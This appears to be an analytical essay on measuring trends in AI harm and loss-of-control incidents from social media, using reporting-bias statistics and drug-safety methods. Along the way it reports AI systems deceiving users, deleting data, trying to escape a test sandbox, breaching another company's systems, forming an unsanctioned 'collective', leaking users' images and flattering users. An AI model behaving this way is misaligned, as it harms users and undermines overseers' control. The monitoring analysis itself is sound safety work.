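Longer windows don't solve this. Suppose a monitor compares each day with the previous 60 days and raises an alarm when the count is more than four times the average. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate that the incidents in their study grew by about 47 percent a month. At that rate, each day's count is only about 1.45 times the average of the previous 60 days, so the growth could continue for years without raising an alarm. A threshold of 1.4 would detect it, but with an average of ten incidents a day, the count would exceed 14 by chance about one day in twelve.

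A cumulative sum is better suited to gradual change. Factories use it to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Each day, the monitor adds the number of posts above the expected level, minus a small allowance, to a running total that can't fall below zero. If the normal level is 200 complaints a day and a fault adds ten, the increase is too small to distinguish from daily variation. With an allowance of five, however, the total grows by about five a day and reaches an alarm level of 70 in roughly two weeks.

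The same alarm would go off if the product gained 5 percent more users and nothing else changed. Twitter had a more extreme version of this problem in 2009, when its user numbers were growing by 1,382 percent a year, according to figures that Sakaki and colleagues cite. Someone who counted earthquakes only from tweets would have concluded that they were becoming much more common, although seismometer readings would have shown otherwise.

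### The fivefold rise in the X study

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of their study with the last 32 and used two other counts from X as baselines. One was the number of posts that passed their first automatic screening, and the other was the number of posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction. The ratios in the last two rows follow from the published counts:

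| | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 negative posts | 0.43 | 1.66 | 3.9 times |

(For the last row, the study's main text gives 4.2, apparently calculated from rounded percentages, and its appendix gives 3.5.)

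Luck can't explain the rise in incidents. If incidents occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is:

$$4.9\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{1/65+1/319}}\approx 3.8\text{ to }6.4$$

The variance of the daily counts was about 1.8 times what independent events would produce. Allowing for that widens the interval to between 3.4 and 7.0, which is still far above 1.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a trend to all 152 days while controlling for the two baselines. The controls lowered the estimated growth from about 47 percent a month to about 27 percent, but it remained statistically significant. Over the four months between the middle of the first window and the middle of the last, 27 percent a month amounts to a 2.6-fold increase. They conclude that general growth in discussion of AI doesn't explain the rise.

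That conclusion seems right, but how much people discuss AI is a poor measure of how they use it. Someone who moves from a chatbot to a coding agent may complain about AI no more often than before, but now uses a system that can delete a database. If many people on X made that switch over the winter, incidents would have risen much faster than negative posts even if the agents hadn't changed. The timing is consistent with this. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first window, 3.6 a day in the next 88 days, and 10.0 a day in the last window. The study lists nine releases of agentic models or frameworks between November and March, including several in February. It says that more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or changes in the models' behaviour could all have contributed.

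Dividing incidents by screened posts can also hide a real increase in harm. A viral story may add hundreds of comments to the screened posts but only one incident to the count, which lowers incidents per post even if harm has not fallen.

### Five reasons a count can rise

The number of incidents a monitor finds is roughly a product of five things:

$$N=U\times h\times s\times p\times f$$

$U$ is the amount of use and $h$ is the number of harms per unit of use. The share of harms that somebody notices is $s$, the share of those that somebody posts about is $p$, and the share of those that the search and classifiers find is $f$. The number of posts found is the product of these five factors, so their changes multiply too. If agent use had tripled during the study, the other four factors would together have to account for an increase of $4.9/3$, or about 1.6 times. This could happen with no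 change in harm per use if the share of harms noticed rose by 10 percent, the share posted about by 20 percent, and the share found by 24 percent. If use had grown fivefold, that growth alone would account for the whole increase. If it had grown tenfold while $s$, $p$ and $f$ stayed constant, harm per use would have halved.

The missing usage figure is a denominator, the total that a count is divided by. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't provide one, because they would need to know in how many interactions a model could have schemed but didn't.

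News coverage could have made people notice and post about a larger share of incidents. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer became news on 12 February, three days into the last window. The study merged the posts about it, so they couldn't inflate the count directly. But a reader who remembered their own AI system doing something similar and posted a screenshot would have added a new incident to the count.

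Changes in the search could have had a similar effect. If the team added a new product name such as OpenClaw partway through without searching earlier posts for it, the count would have jumped. If it collected the autumn posts months later, users would already have deleted some of them, which would also exaggerate the growth. The scoring step is a less likely cause. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored the posts, came out in February 2026, so the team must have scored the October posts after that, with the same model it used for the March posts.

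Even with data from the companies, a monitor would have to decide what counts as use. A developer who asked a chatbot 20 questions a day in October might have an agent running 500 commands a day by March. If the risk per action stays the same, that developer's daily risk is 25 times higher. An engineer comparing two versions of a model needs the rate per action. A regulator may care more about how many people lost their files, even if that number rose only because use grew.

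### The figures for June and July 2026

The X study's team still counts incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up 93.67 percent from an implied 158 in June. With the same allowance for uneven days as before, the confidence interval for the ratio of July's count to June's is about 1.5 to 2.5, so chance is again unlikely to explain the increase.

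The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, but July's 306 incidents in 31 days is almost exactly the rate that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X, where they counted 319 between 9 February and 12 March. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that the last two months set records. If that means June and July, the Observatory must have changed its method or revised its earlier counts, because June had 158 incidents and either February or March had at least 160. The claim would make more sense if it referred to July and August.

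Daily News also gives a total of 1,664 incidents by August. If that total runs from October 2025 to the end of July 2026, and the counts are comparable, the missing months follow by subtraction:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March | 319 | 10.0 |
| 13 March to 31 May | 502 | 6.3 |
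| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

On these figures, incidents fell after March and returned to the earlier level in July. The News International instead dates more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone, which would raise the spring figure and make June look even lower by comparison. "Almost double" is accurate, but a reader who saw only June and July could easily think incidents had been climbing steadily since the winter.

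A lot of news that summer also gave people reason to look for misbehaving agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) assesses a breach of systems at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that around 700 AI systems had formed an informal "collective" with its own message board, and a security test in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations. Stories like these could lead people to check what their own agents had been doing, and to post about things they would previously have ignored.

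A monitor could test this by recording when each incident happened as well as when someone posted about it. If many of the July posts described events from April or May, people had probably become more willing to post. If the increase began before the stories broke, the stories didn't start it. The monitor could also check whether the increase was limited to products in the news.

According to InternetUA, the Observatory says its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to speak publicly about failures. The News International reports that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception. That proportion may be a better warning of rising harm than the total number of incidents, because wider use alone should increase mild and severe incidents by about the same factor. A rise in it isn't conclusive, though, because people who have read about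 a dramatic case may be more inclined to post about dramatic ones.

The OECD's automated news monitor then recorded news of the rising count as an incident in its own right, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Anyone who used that database to confirm the Observatory's trend would partly be counting reports of the trend.

### Comparing products when use is unknown

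Drug regulators have a similar problem. They know how many people have reported a rash after taking a drug, but often not how many people took it. One of their standard tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for all the others:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

For an AI product, $a$ could be the number of posts that report deleted files, and $b$ the number that report any other problem. The counts $c$ and $d$ are the same for all other products combined. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 posts reporting problems with one coding assistant mention deleted files, compared with 60 of 12,000 for all other products. The shares are 2 percent and 0.5 percent, so the PRR is 4.

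The 95 percent confidence interval is about 2.7 to 6.0. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The assistant meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared statistic over 50.

The ratio removes the effect of a product's popularity. If the assistant had three times as many users, and they complained in the same way, it would have 120 reports of deleted files among 6,000 complaints, and the PRR would still be 4. For the same reason, the PRR doesn't change if one product's users post more than another's, or if a filter finds only half of the complaints, as long as it misses the same share of every kind.

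The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't correct for differences in what people use the products for. A chatbot with no access to a user's files can't delete them, so almost any coding assistant will look dangerous when compared with chatbots. It should be compared with other coding assistants. The PRR also doesn't correct for publicity about a particular failure. If a newspaper reports that a coding assistant deletes files, the assistant's users will post more about deleted files but not about slow responses, and the PRR for deleted files will rise.

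Unrelated complaints can also change the PRR. Suppose a wave of posts saying that the assistant "got dumber" adds 2,000 complaints. Deleted files now account for 40 of 4,000 complaints, and the PRR falls to 2, although the assistant has deleted as many files as before. Similarly, if a company fixes all its minor faults, its PRR for deleted files will go up even if the number of deletions stays the same.

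A viral story about a competitor can also hide a problem with the assistant. If 112 people post about one competitor's agent deleting someone's files, and the monitor hasn't merged the posts, the other products have 172 reports among 12,112 complaints. Their share rises to 1.4 percent and the assistant's PRR falls from 4 to 1.4, so the assistant no longer meets the rule of thumb.

A PRR of 4 means that deleted files make up four times as large a share of complaints about the assistant as of complaints about other products, not that the assistant is four times as likely to delete files. If every product began deleting twice as many files, the PRR would hardly change, so it is useful for finding an unusual product but not a problem that affects the whole industry.

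A monitor that calculates the ratio for every product and every type of failure will also get some false alarms. The software that merged posts in the X study recognised 20 product or company names and listed 17 types of action, which makes 340 pairs. If none of the pairs had a real problem, and each had a 2.5 percent chance of a confidence interval entirely above 1, eight or nine would still trigger false alarms. Requiring a PRR of at least 2 and several separate incidents would remove many of these.

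The 2.9-fold increase per screened post in the X study is calculated the same way, but it compares months instead of products, with 319 incidents among 53,449 posts against 65 among 31,159. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses. It allows for growth in the number of people posting about AI misbehaviour, but not for publicity about one kind of failure or a change in what people use AI for.

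### Finding a better denominator

The companies have the figures that would settle much of this. According to The News International, the Observatory wants them to monitor and disclose serious incidents. It would help if they also disclosed usage figures for each agent, such as sessions and commands per month. Without those, a company's own incident count, like one from X, can't show whether incidents are becoming more frequent relative to use.

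Until then, a monitor could use posts in which nothing went wrong as a baseline, since people often share screenshots of a coding agent doing ordinary work. Each month it could randomly sample posts that name an agent and include an image, and estimate how many show routine use. This would be a better baseline than negative posts about AI, many of which have nothing to do with agents. If routine-use posts tripled during the X study's period, the unexplained increase would be about 1.6 times instead of 4.9.

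This would account for changes both in how much people use agents and in how readily they post screenshots of them. It would still be misleading if people became more eager to share failures than successes. Public code repositories could provide a second estimate, since some coding agents sign the changes they make, whether or not anyone posts about them.

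## Who does not post, and which harms stay invisible

Even a perfect denominator can't reveal harms that nobody posts about. Reporting bias is the difference between the harms that occur and those that people notice and post about. It distorts trends when it changes over time, and even when it stays constant, it can hide some kinds of harm almost completely. Disaster researchers face a similar problem because people in the places a storm hits hardest may stop posting.

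### When damaged places go quiet

People in a flooded neighbourhood may have no power, no phone signal or no time to tweet, and some will have left. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, researchers found that half of the deaths in New York occurred in an area with relatively little Twitter activity.

Researchers later measured this kind of silence in nine cities and regions that Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate hit in 2017. They divided the land into nearly 7,000 hexagons of 10 square kilometres each. For every hexagon, they counted the tweets with coordinates over a normal six-week period, then compared them with the tweets during the storm and the week after it:

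$$\delta=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the number of tweets in one part of a day during the storm, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the normal average and standard deviation for that part of the day. A hexagon that normally averages 20 tweets, with a standard deviation of 8, scores −2 if it produces four.

Tweeting fell slightly in most hexagons and rose sharply in a few, with scores from −2.7 to 81.2. The number of tweets can't fall below zero, so a surge stands out on a map much more than a silence.

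The researchers then compared these changes with federal ratings of building damage. In the Florida Keys, which Irma hit first and hardest, the rank correlation between damage and the change in tweets was −0.31 on the day of landfall (on a scale from −1 to 1), meaning the worst-damaged hexagons tended to lose the most tweets. In Houston, on the day Harvey did the most damage, the correlation was +0.08, so damaged areas were very slightly busier than usual. Looking only for surges in tweets would have helped a relief team a little in Houston but misled it in the Keys.

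A lack of posts is also hard to interpret. More than six million people evacuated because of Irma, so a neighbourhood with no posts may be empty, or it may have lost its phone signal and need more rescuers. The researchers had also planned to include Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria reportedly destroyed almost all power and communications, but they left it out because an unusually large share of the tweets that seemed to come from the island after landfall had apparently false locations.

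Poverty and age also affect who posts. For Harvey, the same research compared areas on 13 measures of vulnerability, including poverty, disability and the share of residents over 65. Vulnerable areas produced fewer tweets during the storm, but not in normal weeks. In New York after Sandy, a community's social and economic characteristics predicted its number of disaster tweets better than its population or the damage it suffered did. However, *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?* found that physically vulnerable communities responded more intensely on social media before Sandy struck.

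A sudden drop in posts is informative only where people were posting before. A relief team knows roughly how many tweets a neighbourhood normally produces, so it can notice a drop. Most people harmed by an AI system have never posted about that system, so there is no drop to detect. If a forum about a chatbot goes quiet, its users may have moved to another product.

### Five steps from a harm to a post

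Before an AI harm can appear in a public post, somebody has to notice it, blame an AI system, be free to talk about it, use the platform and care enough to write. If half of the people at each step went on to the next, only about 3 percent of harms would become posts. These invented cases each fail at a different step:

| Step | Harm | Why there is no post |
|---|---|---|
| Notice it | A chatbot gives slightly wrong tax advice | The user overpays and never finds out |
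| Blame an AI system | A hiring program rejects older applicants too often | They receive ordinary rejection letters |
| Be free to speak | A coding agent destroys a client's data | The developer's contract forbids discussing it |
| Use the platform | An AI note-taking tool records the wrong drug for a retired patient | The patient doesn't use X or Reddit |
| Care to write | A billing assistant overcharges a million people by $2 | Nobody loses enough to bother |

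Some people notice a failure only because they check. Rowe and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose AI tool repeatedly confirmed that a system was fully set up. The user then tested the system and found that the backend didn't exist. Someone who believed the tool and didn't test the system would have had nothing to post about yet.

The biased hiring program is harder to detect than the table suggests. Suppose it rejects 70 of every 100 younger applicants and 76 of every 100 equally qualified older ones. Six of the 76 were rejected because of their age, but none of the 76 can tell whether they are among the six. Even if all 76 knew that a program had rejected them and posted about it, their posts wouldn't show the bias without a comparison with the younger applicants. The hiring complaints in the Reddit study mostly concern things an applicant can see or reasonably suspect, such as one-way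 video interviews, undisclosed criteria and a lack of accommodations for disabled people.

Pseudonyms make it easier to speak on Reddit. One user described a junior colleague pasting more than 200 customer records into a chatbot, an incident few people would post about under their own name. A pseudonym helps less when people post screenshots, which the X study relied on, because a screenshot can identify an employer.

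The last example in the table involves a total loss of $2 million, far more than most people lose when an AI agent deletes their files. But a monitor that looks for dramatic stories would find the posts about deleted files first.

Because the five steps multiply, equal numbers of posts can represent very different numbers of harms. The rates below are invented:

| Share of people who | Deleted folder | Biased rejection |
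|---|---|---|
| Notice or suspect a harm | 100% | 30% |
| Then blame an AI system | 95% | 10% |
| Are free to speak | 70% | 90% |
| Use the platform | 25% | 25% |
| Write a post | 10% | 10% |
| Share of harms that become posts | 1.7% | 0.07% |

At these rates, 1,600 deleted folders and 40,000 biased rejections would each produce about 27 posts.

### When relatives report instead

Delusions linked to chatbots are particularly hard to detect. A person who believes that a chatbot has become conscious, or has helped them make a historic discovery, may see nothing wrong, so someone else often has to report the harm. The person may post about it as good news, and the Reddit study's filter would probably discard that post because it looked for negative concerns or outcomes.

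*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through a website form run by the Human Line Project, a support group whose chief executive co-wrote the study. People who said that a chatbot had harmed their own mental health wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. A pair of clinically experienced raters coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

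The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The two groups described quite different things:

| Feature of the report | By the affected person | By somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
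| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Loss of insight means that a person doesn't recognise their beliefs as a symptom of illness, so other people report it more often than the person affected does. Relatives can also see a user withdrawing from friends, while the user knows what the chatbot wrote. Collecting reports only from users or only from relatives would give a misleading picture of the harm.

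Differences between the forms may explain part of the gap. The form for relatives and friends included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious. Morrin and colleagues also note that relatives may mainly report the more severe or conspicuous cases. The four deaths by suicide could only be reported second-hand.

However, relatives don't always report a harm when the person affected doesn't. Of the 13 reports about people under 18, 12 came from the young people themselves. Parents may not know what their children discuss with a chatbot, or may not have heard of the support group.

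The 185 reports can't show how common these harms are, because they come from people who found the group and wanted to report something. They are retrospective and unverified, and Morrin and colleagues say they can't establish that a chatbot caused the harm. Raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions, with a kappa of 0.52. The reports still show what an investigation should look for, including periods of isolation that a search of public posts might miss.

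They also suggest that first-hand reports could reach a monitor late. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months. If people post only after recognising that their beliefs were false, a fault that began in spring may not show up in public posts until late summer. Relatives may report sooner, but a monitor would have to match their posts with later first-hand ones to avoid counting one person's illness as two incidents.

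### Who uses X and Reddit

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media* (Bonnett, 2026) reports that 25 percent of adults used Reddit, compared with 84 percent for YouTube and 70 percent for Facebook. About a fifth of American adults used X in 2025. Even if nobody used both Reddit and X, more than half of adults would use neither, and many of those who do use them rarely post.

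The gap is also large worldwide. Rowe and colleagues cite 450 million weekly users for Reddit, while Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million for ChatGPT. If both figures are right, at least half of ChatGPT's weekly users don't use Reddit in the same week, even if every Reddit user also uses ChatGPT.

Reddit's users are more likely than the general population to be young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues say their taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They didn't systematically test their model on languages other than English, so adding forums in Spanish or Hindi would not necessarily fix this.

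AI systems affect some people who have never used them. The Reddit study includes posts from people worried that doctors or other professionals had entered their personal information into AI tools without consent. An older patient who sees more doctors may be more exposed to this than a young programmer, but is less likely to write about it on Reddit.

The two platforms have different biases, so combining their posts could help. But people who use neither would still be missed, and someone who posts the same story on both may be counted twice. A monitor could also collect complaints from helplines, advice charities and trade unions. These have their own biases, but people can contact them privately.

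### What Reddit users added to an expert list

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, which divides AI risks into 24 categories based on existing research. Two researchers independently judged how fully the Reddit taxonomy covered each category, then settled their disagreements. They found it fully covered 13 categories, partly covered 8 and didn't cover 3.

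The three missing categories are the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The partly covered categories tend to be broader in MIT's version. For example, the Reddit taxonomy includes cyberattacks but doesn't explicitly mention weapons development.

These gaps reflect what people write about. Over 70 percent of the harm posts describe harm to the person posting, and individuals can't easily trace a higher electricity price or a loss of political influence to a particular AI product. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing subjects, but too few to form a category.

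The way the researchers built the taxonomy could also exclude harms that few people posted about, even if the filter had found them. A language model extracted short descriptions of harms from the posts and merged them into about 43,000 concepts. The researchers then ranked the concepts by number of posts and used only the top 20,000 to create the categories. A team looking for new harms could have people read a random sample of the roughly 23,000 discarded concepts.

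An MIT category also counts as "covered" if the Reddit taxonomy has a matching category, regardless of how much of the harm appears in posts. Unfair discrimination counts as fully covered because Reddit users complain about biased hiring and demographic bias, but most of the 40,000 biased rejections in the invented example above would still be missing from the posts.

In the other direction, Rowe and colleagues list four harms that they found on Reddit but not in MIT's taxonomy:

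- Pay algorithms that gig workers, such as delivery drivers and data labellers, consider deceptive or unpredictable.
- Products that use people's data to train AI without meaningful consent, sometimes because an update has reset their privacy settings.
- Extra work for employees whose managers introduce AI tools before the tools are ready.
- Grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion.

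The first three may be more detailed versions of risks that MIT already includes. In their comparison, Rowe and colleagues match the category for gig workers, among others, to MIT's category on inequality and declining job quality. They match the category for training without consent to MIT's category on the devaluation of human effort, and partly match the one for exaggerated claims about AI, which contains many of the workplace complaints, to competitive dynamics. Only grief for an AI companion has no apparent match, and they say they found no direct equivalent in any of the expert taxonomies they reviewed.

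The extra detail is still useful because a regulator needs it to know which fix to ask for. MIT has one category for breaches of privacy, while the Reddit taxonomy divides about 74,000 privacy posts into leaks of personal information, leaks of company data, training without consent, and surveillance. A company might fix leaks of personal information by separating users' sessions more reliably, and training without consent by making an opt-out permanent.

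### What developers find in their own records

Developers can look for misconduct by their models that no user has noticed. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. By comparison, the X study's team had reportedly counted 1,664 incidents by August.

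The developers' figure mixes real use with internal tests, including some in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. The figure therefore doesn't mean that users miss more than nine out of ten harms.

Companies run so many tests that even rare misconduct produces a large count. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave a restricted test environment in 1.5 percent of one set of test runs, which Anthropic had designed so that the model couldn't complete the task without leaving. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents with no member of the public present.

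Some of the incidents did affect the public. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on other websites. Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it couldn't notify the people affected. Those users therefore had no way to know that they should complain. A search of public posts could find news stories about the leak, but probably not a first-hand report.

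Users can also find harms that developers' records don't show. A log records what a person typed and what the system did, but not whether the person later lost a job or stopped seeing friends. It also doesn't show what happened to people who never used the product, such as a patient whose doctor entered their details.

If a developer published a list of confirmed incidents from real use, a monitor could compare it with its own list and estimate how many both had missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations:

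$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of incidents on the two lists and $m$ is the number on both. Suppose the developer has 200 incidents, the monitor has 100, and ten appear on both. The developer found a tenth of the monitor's incidents. If its 200 incidents are also a tenth of all incidents, there were about 2,000 in total, and the two lists together contain only 290 of them.

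The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely, because severe incidents attract the attention of both engineers and the public, and a developer may learn of an incident from a post. Both effects increase the overlap, so the true total would probably be higher than 2,000. The estimate would also leave out incidents that neither list could contain.

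### What weighting can correct

Survey researchers correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. A monitor could do the same if it knew enough about the people who post. In an invented example, people over 65 make up 20 percent of a chatbot's users but only 40 of the 1,000 people who post about being harmed by it. Twelve of those 40 describe fraud, compared with 48 of the 960 younger posters.

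Fraud accounts for 60 of the 1,000 reports, or 6 percent. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the chatbot's users gives:

$$0.20\times30\%+0.80\times5\%=10\%$$

The monitor would see this share if older people wrote a fifth of the reports and the fraud rate within each group stayed the same. The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on only 40 older people. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 13 percent.

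Weighting posts by age works only if the older people who post resemble the older people who don't. An older person who uses Reddit every day may recognise scams better than most people their age, or may have more contact with scammers, and the monitor can't tell which from weighting. The monitor also needs to know each author's age, which most posts don't mention. It could use a model to estimate ages from the writing, but the estimates would introduce new errors, and many users would reasonably object to being profiled this way.

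If none of the 1,000 reports came from people over 65, there would be no reports from that group to weight. Weighting also can't reveal a harm that people in every group fail to notice. If none of the reports mentioned a biased hiring program, a monitor could give each older person's report five times the weight and the total for that harm would still be zero.

The same limit applies to estimating how many harms each post represents. If a monitor knew that 0.07 percent of biased rejections became posts, it could divide 27 posts by that rate and estimate roughly 40,000 such rejections. In practice it would have to guess the rate, and a guess ten times too high would make the estimate ten times too low.

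Finding no posts would be only weak evidence that biased rejections are rare. A count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to about three posts, so at a reporting rate of 0.07 percent, there could have been more than 4,000 biased rejections. If the reporting rate were zero, there could have been any number.

Researchers who survey randomly chosen people can reach those who don't post, and might find the $2 overcharge by asking them to check their bills. But respondents can't report bias in the hiring program if they have no way to see it. Researchers have to find that bias by comparing how the program treats different groups, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

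## Testing for early warning, and acting on a signal

Despite these gaps, public posts could be valuable if they reveal some harms sooner than other sources do. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI. Health researchers have tested it for drug side effects and influenza, with discouraging results.

### Drug side effects on Twitter and Facebook

The WEB-RADR project tested whether social media could reveal side effects before drug-safety specialists had established them. For *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) collected Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 about 75 drugs. Software extracted the drugs and symptoms mentioned in the posts. The researchers checked the results against two lists of confirmed problems, one of 200 validated safety signals and one of 62 changes that the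 US Food and Drug Administration had made to drug labels. They had 4.3 million posts about the drugs on the first list and 2.0 million about those on the second.

They scored each pair of a drug and a symptom by simply counting posts, by the proportional reporting ratio, and by a measure called the information component:

$$IC=\log_2\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

$O$ is the number of posts that mention both the drug and the symptom, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. The information component resembles the PMI score for choosing search terms, but adding 0.5 to both $O$ and $E$ stops one or two posts from producing a very high score. If one post appears where chance predicts 0.01, $\log_2(O/E)$ is 6.6 but the information component is 1.6.

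Caster and colleagues ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which doctors and patients report directly. The table gives the AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5, and the largest number of problems that any method flagged before they became officially known:

| | Social media posts | VigiBase reports |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, validated signals | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
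| AUC, label changes | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Validated signals flagged early | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes flagged early | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The posts did no better than guessing. Even the direct reports gave early warning of at most a third of the problems, so early warning is hard with any source.

Part of the explanation is that the software mostly matched text against a dictionary. In *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) call this an extremely basic approach even for its time. Patients rarely describe symptoms in medical terms. A current language model would recognise many more of their descriptions, but it couldn't find reactions that nobody posted about.

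Golder and colleagues reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source of drug-safety data. The researchers supported using posts as a supplement in 47 studies and opposed it in five. Nine studies found that side effects appeared earlier on social media, while three concluded that routine monitoring wouldn't speed up detection. Many studies found that posts mostly described less serious reactions. The favourable conclusions deserve some caution because Golder and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the studies, and only 13 studies had tried to separate personal experience from other mentions of a side effect.

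Where people post also matters. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings*, a review of 14 studies, found signals between three months and nine years before regulators acted. Most of the studies with useful results used specialised health forums, where more posts come from patients. By analogy, a forum for users of one AI product might give better warning than a search of all of X. The nine-year lead probably overstates the benefit, because a regulator may know about a problem long before it changes a label.

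### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. The official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually came out about two weeks late, so a reliable immediate estimate would have been useful.

To build Google Flu Trends, Google looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points on flu. With so many terms, some were bound to match by coincidence. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which rise and fall with the seasons much as flu does. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual winter pattern. Someone who picked search terms for AI harms because they fitted last year's incidents would also risk choosing coincidental matches and missing incidents that follow a different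 pattern.

Google revised the system in 2009, but between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. At one point in early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google probably caused some of the error by changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. These changes could lead more people to search for flu treatments even if no more people were ill. X and Reddit also change what they show people, which could affect how much people post about AI.

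A simple projection from old CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error 36 percent smaller than that of Google's search-based estimates. Combining the two sources reduced the error by another quarter. The searches therefore contained useful information, but only when continually corrected with official data. No comparable official series exists for AI harms.

This failure matters most when estimating how common a harm is. A monitor meant only to detect a new kind of fault doesn't need an accurate estimate, so gradual drift would affect it less.

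### Grief over withdrawn AI companions

The Reddit study has the clearest example of a fast public reaction to a change in an AI product. Rowe and colleagues classified about 8,500 posts, or 1.5 percent of their harm posts, as grief over AI companions that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts spiked over GPT-4o in August 2025 and February 2026, with smaller increases when Character.AI restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and when it phased out older models the following spring.

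Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in their data within days, much sooner than a conventional incident report would appear. But they saw this only in retrospect. They chose their forums using posts from May and June 2026, and built their categories from all 18 months of data, including both spikes. A monitor running in August 2025 would have had no category for this grief unless someone had anticipated it.

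The cause was already known, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o openly. The posts added evidence of how badly some users had taken it. The backlash that brought the model back for a time also shows that public complaints can change a company's decision even if nobody is monitoring them systematically.

Two spikes with obvious explanations also can't show how often spikes occur by chance. The study's taxonomy has 47 subcategories, so 18 months (78 weeks) of data gives 3,666 weekly counts. If each count had a 1 percent chance of jumping at random, we would expect about 37 jumps. AI companies release updates so often that a researcher could probably match many of these jumps to a plausible event.

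### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Besides praising users, ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025) covers the chief executive's replies on X, and Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces an earlier complaint.

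| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April | A user on X calls ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" |
| 24 to 25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 25 April | Altman agrees with a complaint on X that the model is acting like a yes-man, and promises a fix |
| 27 April | Altman calls the model "annoying"; that night OpenAI changes its instructions |
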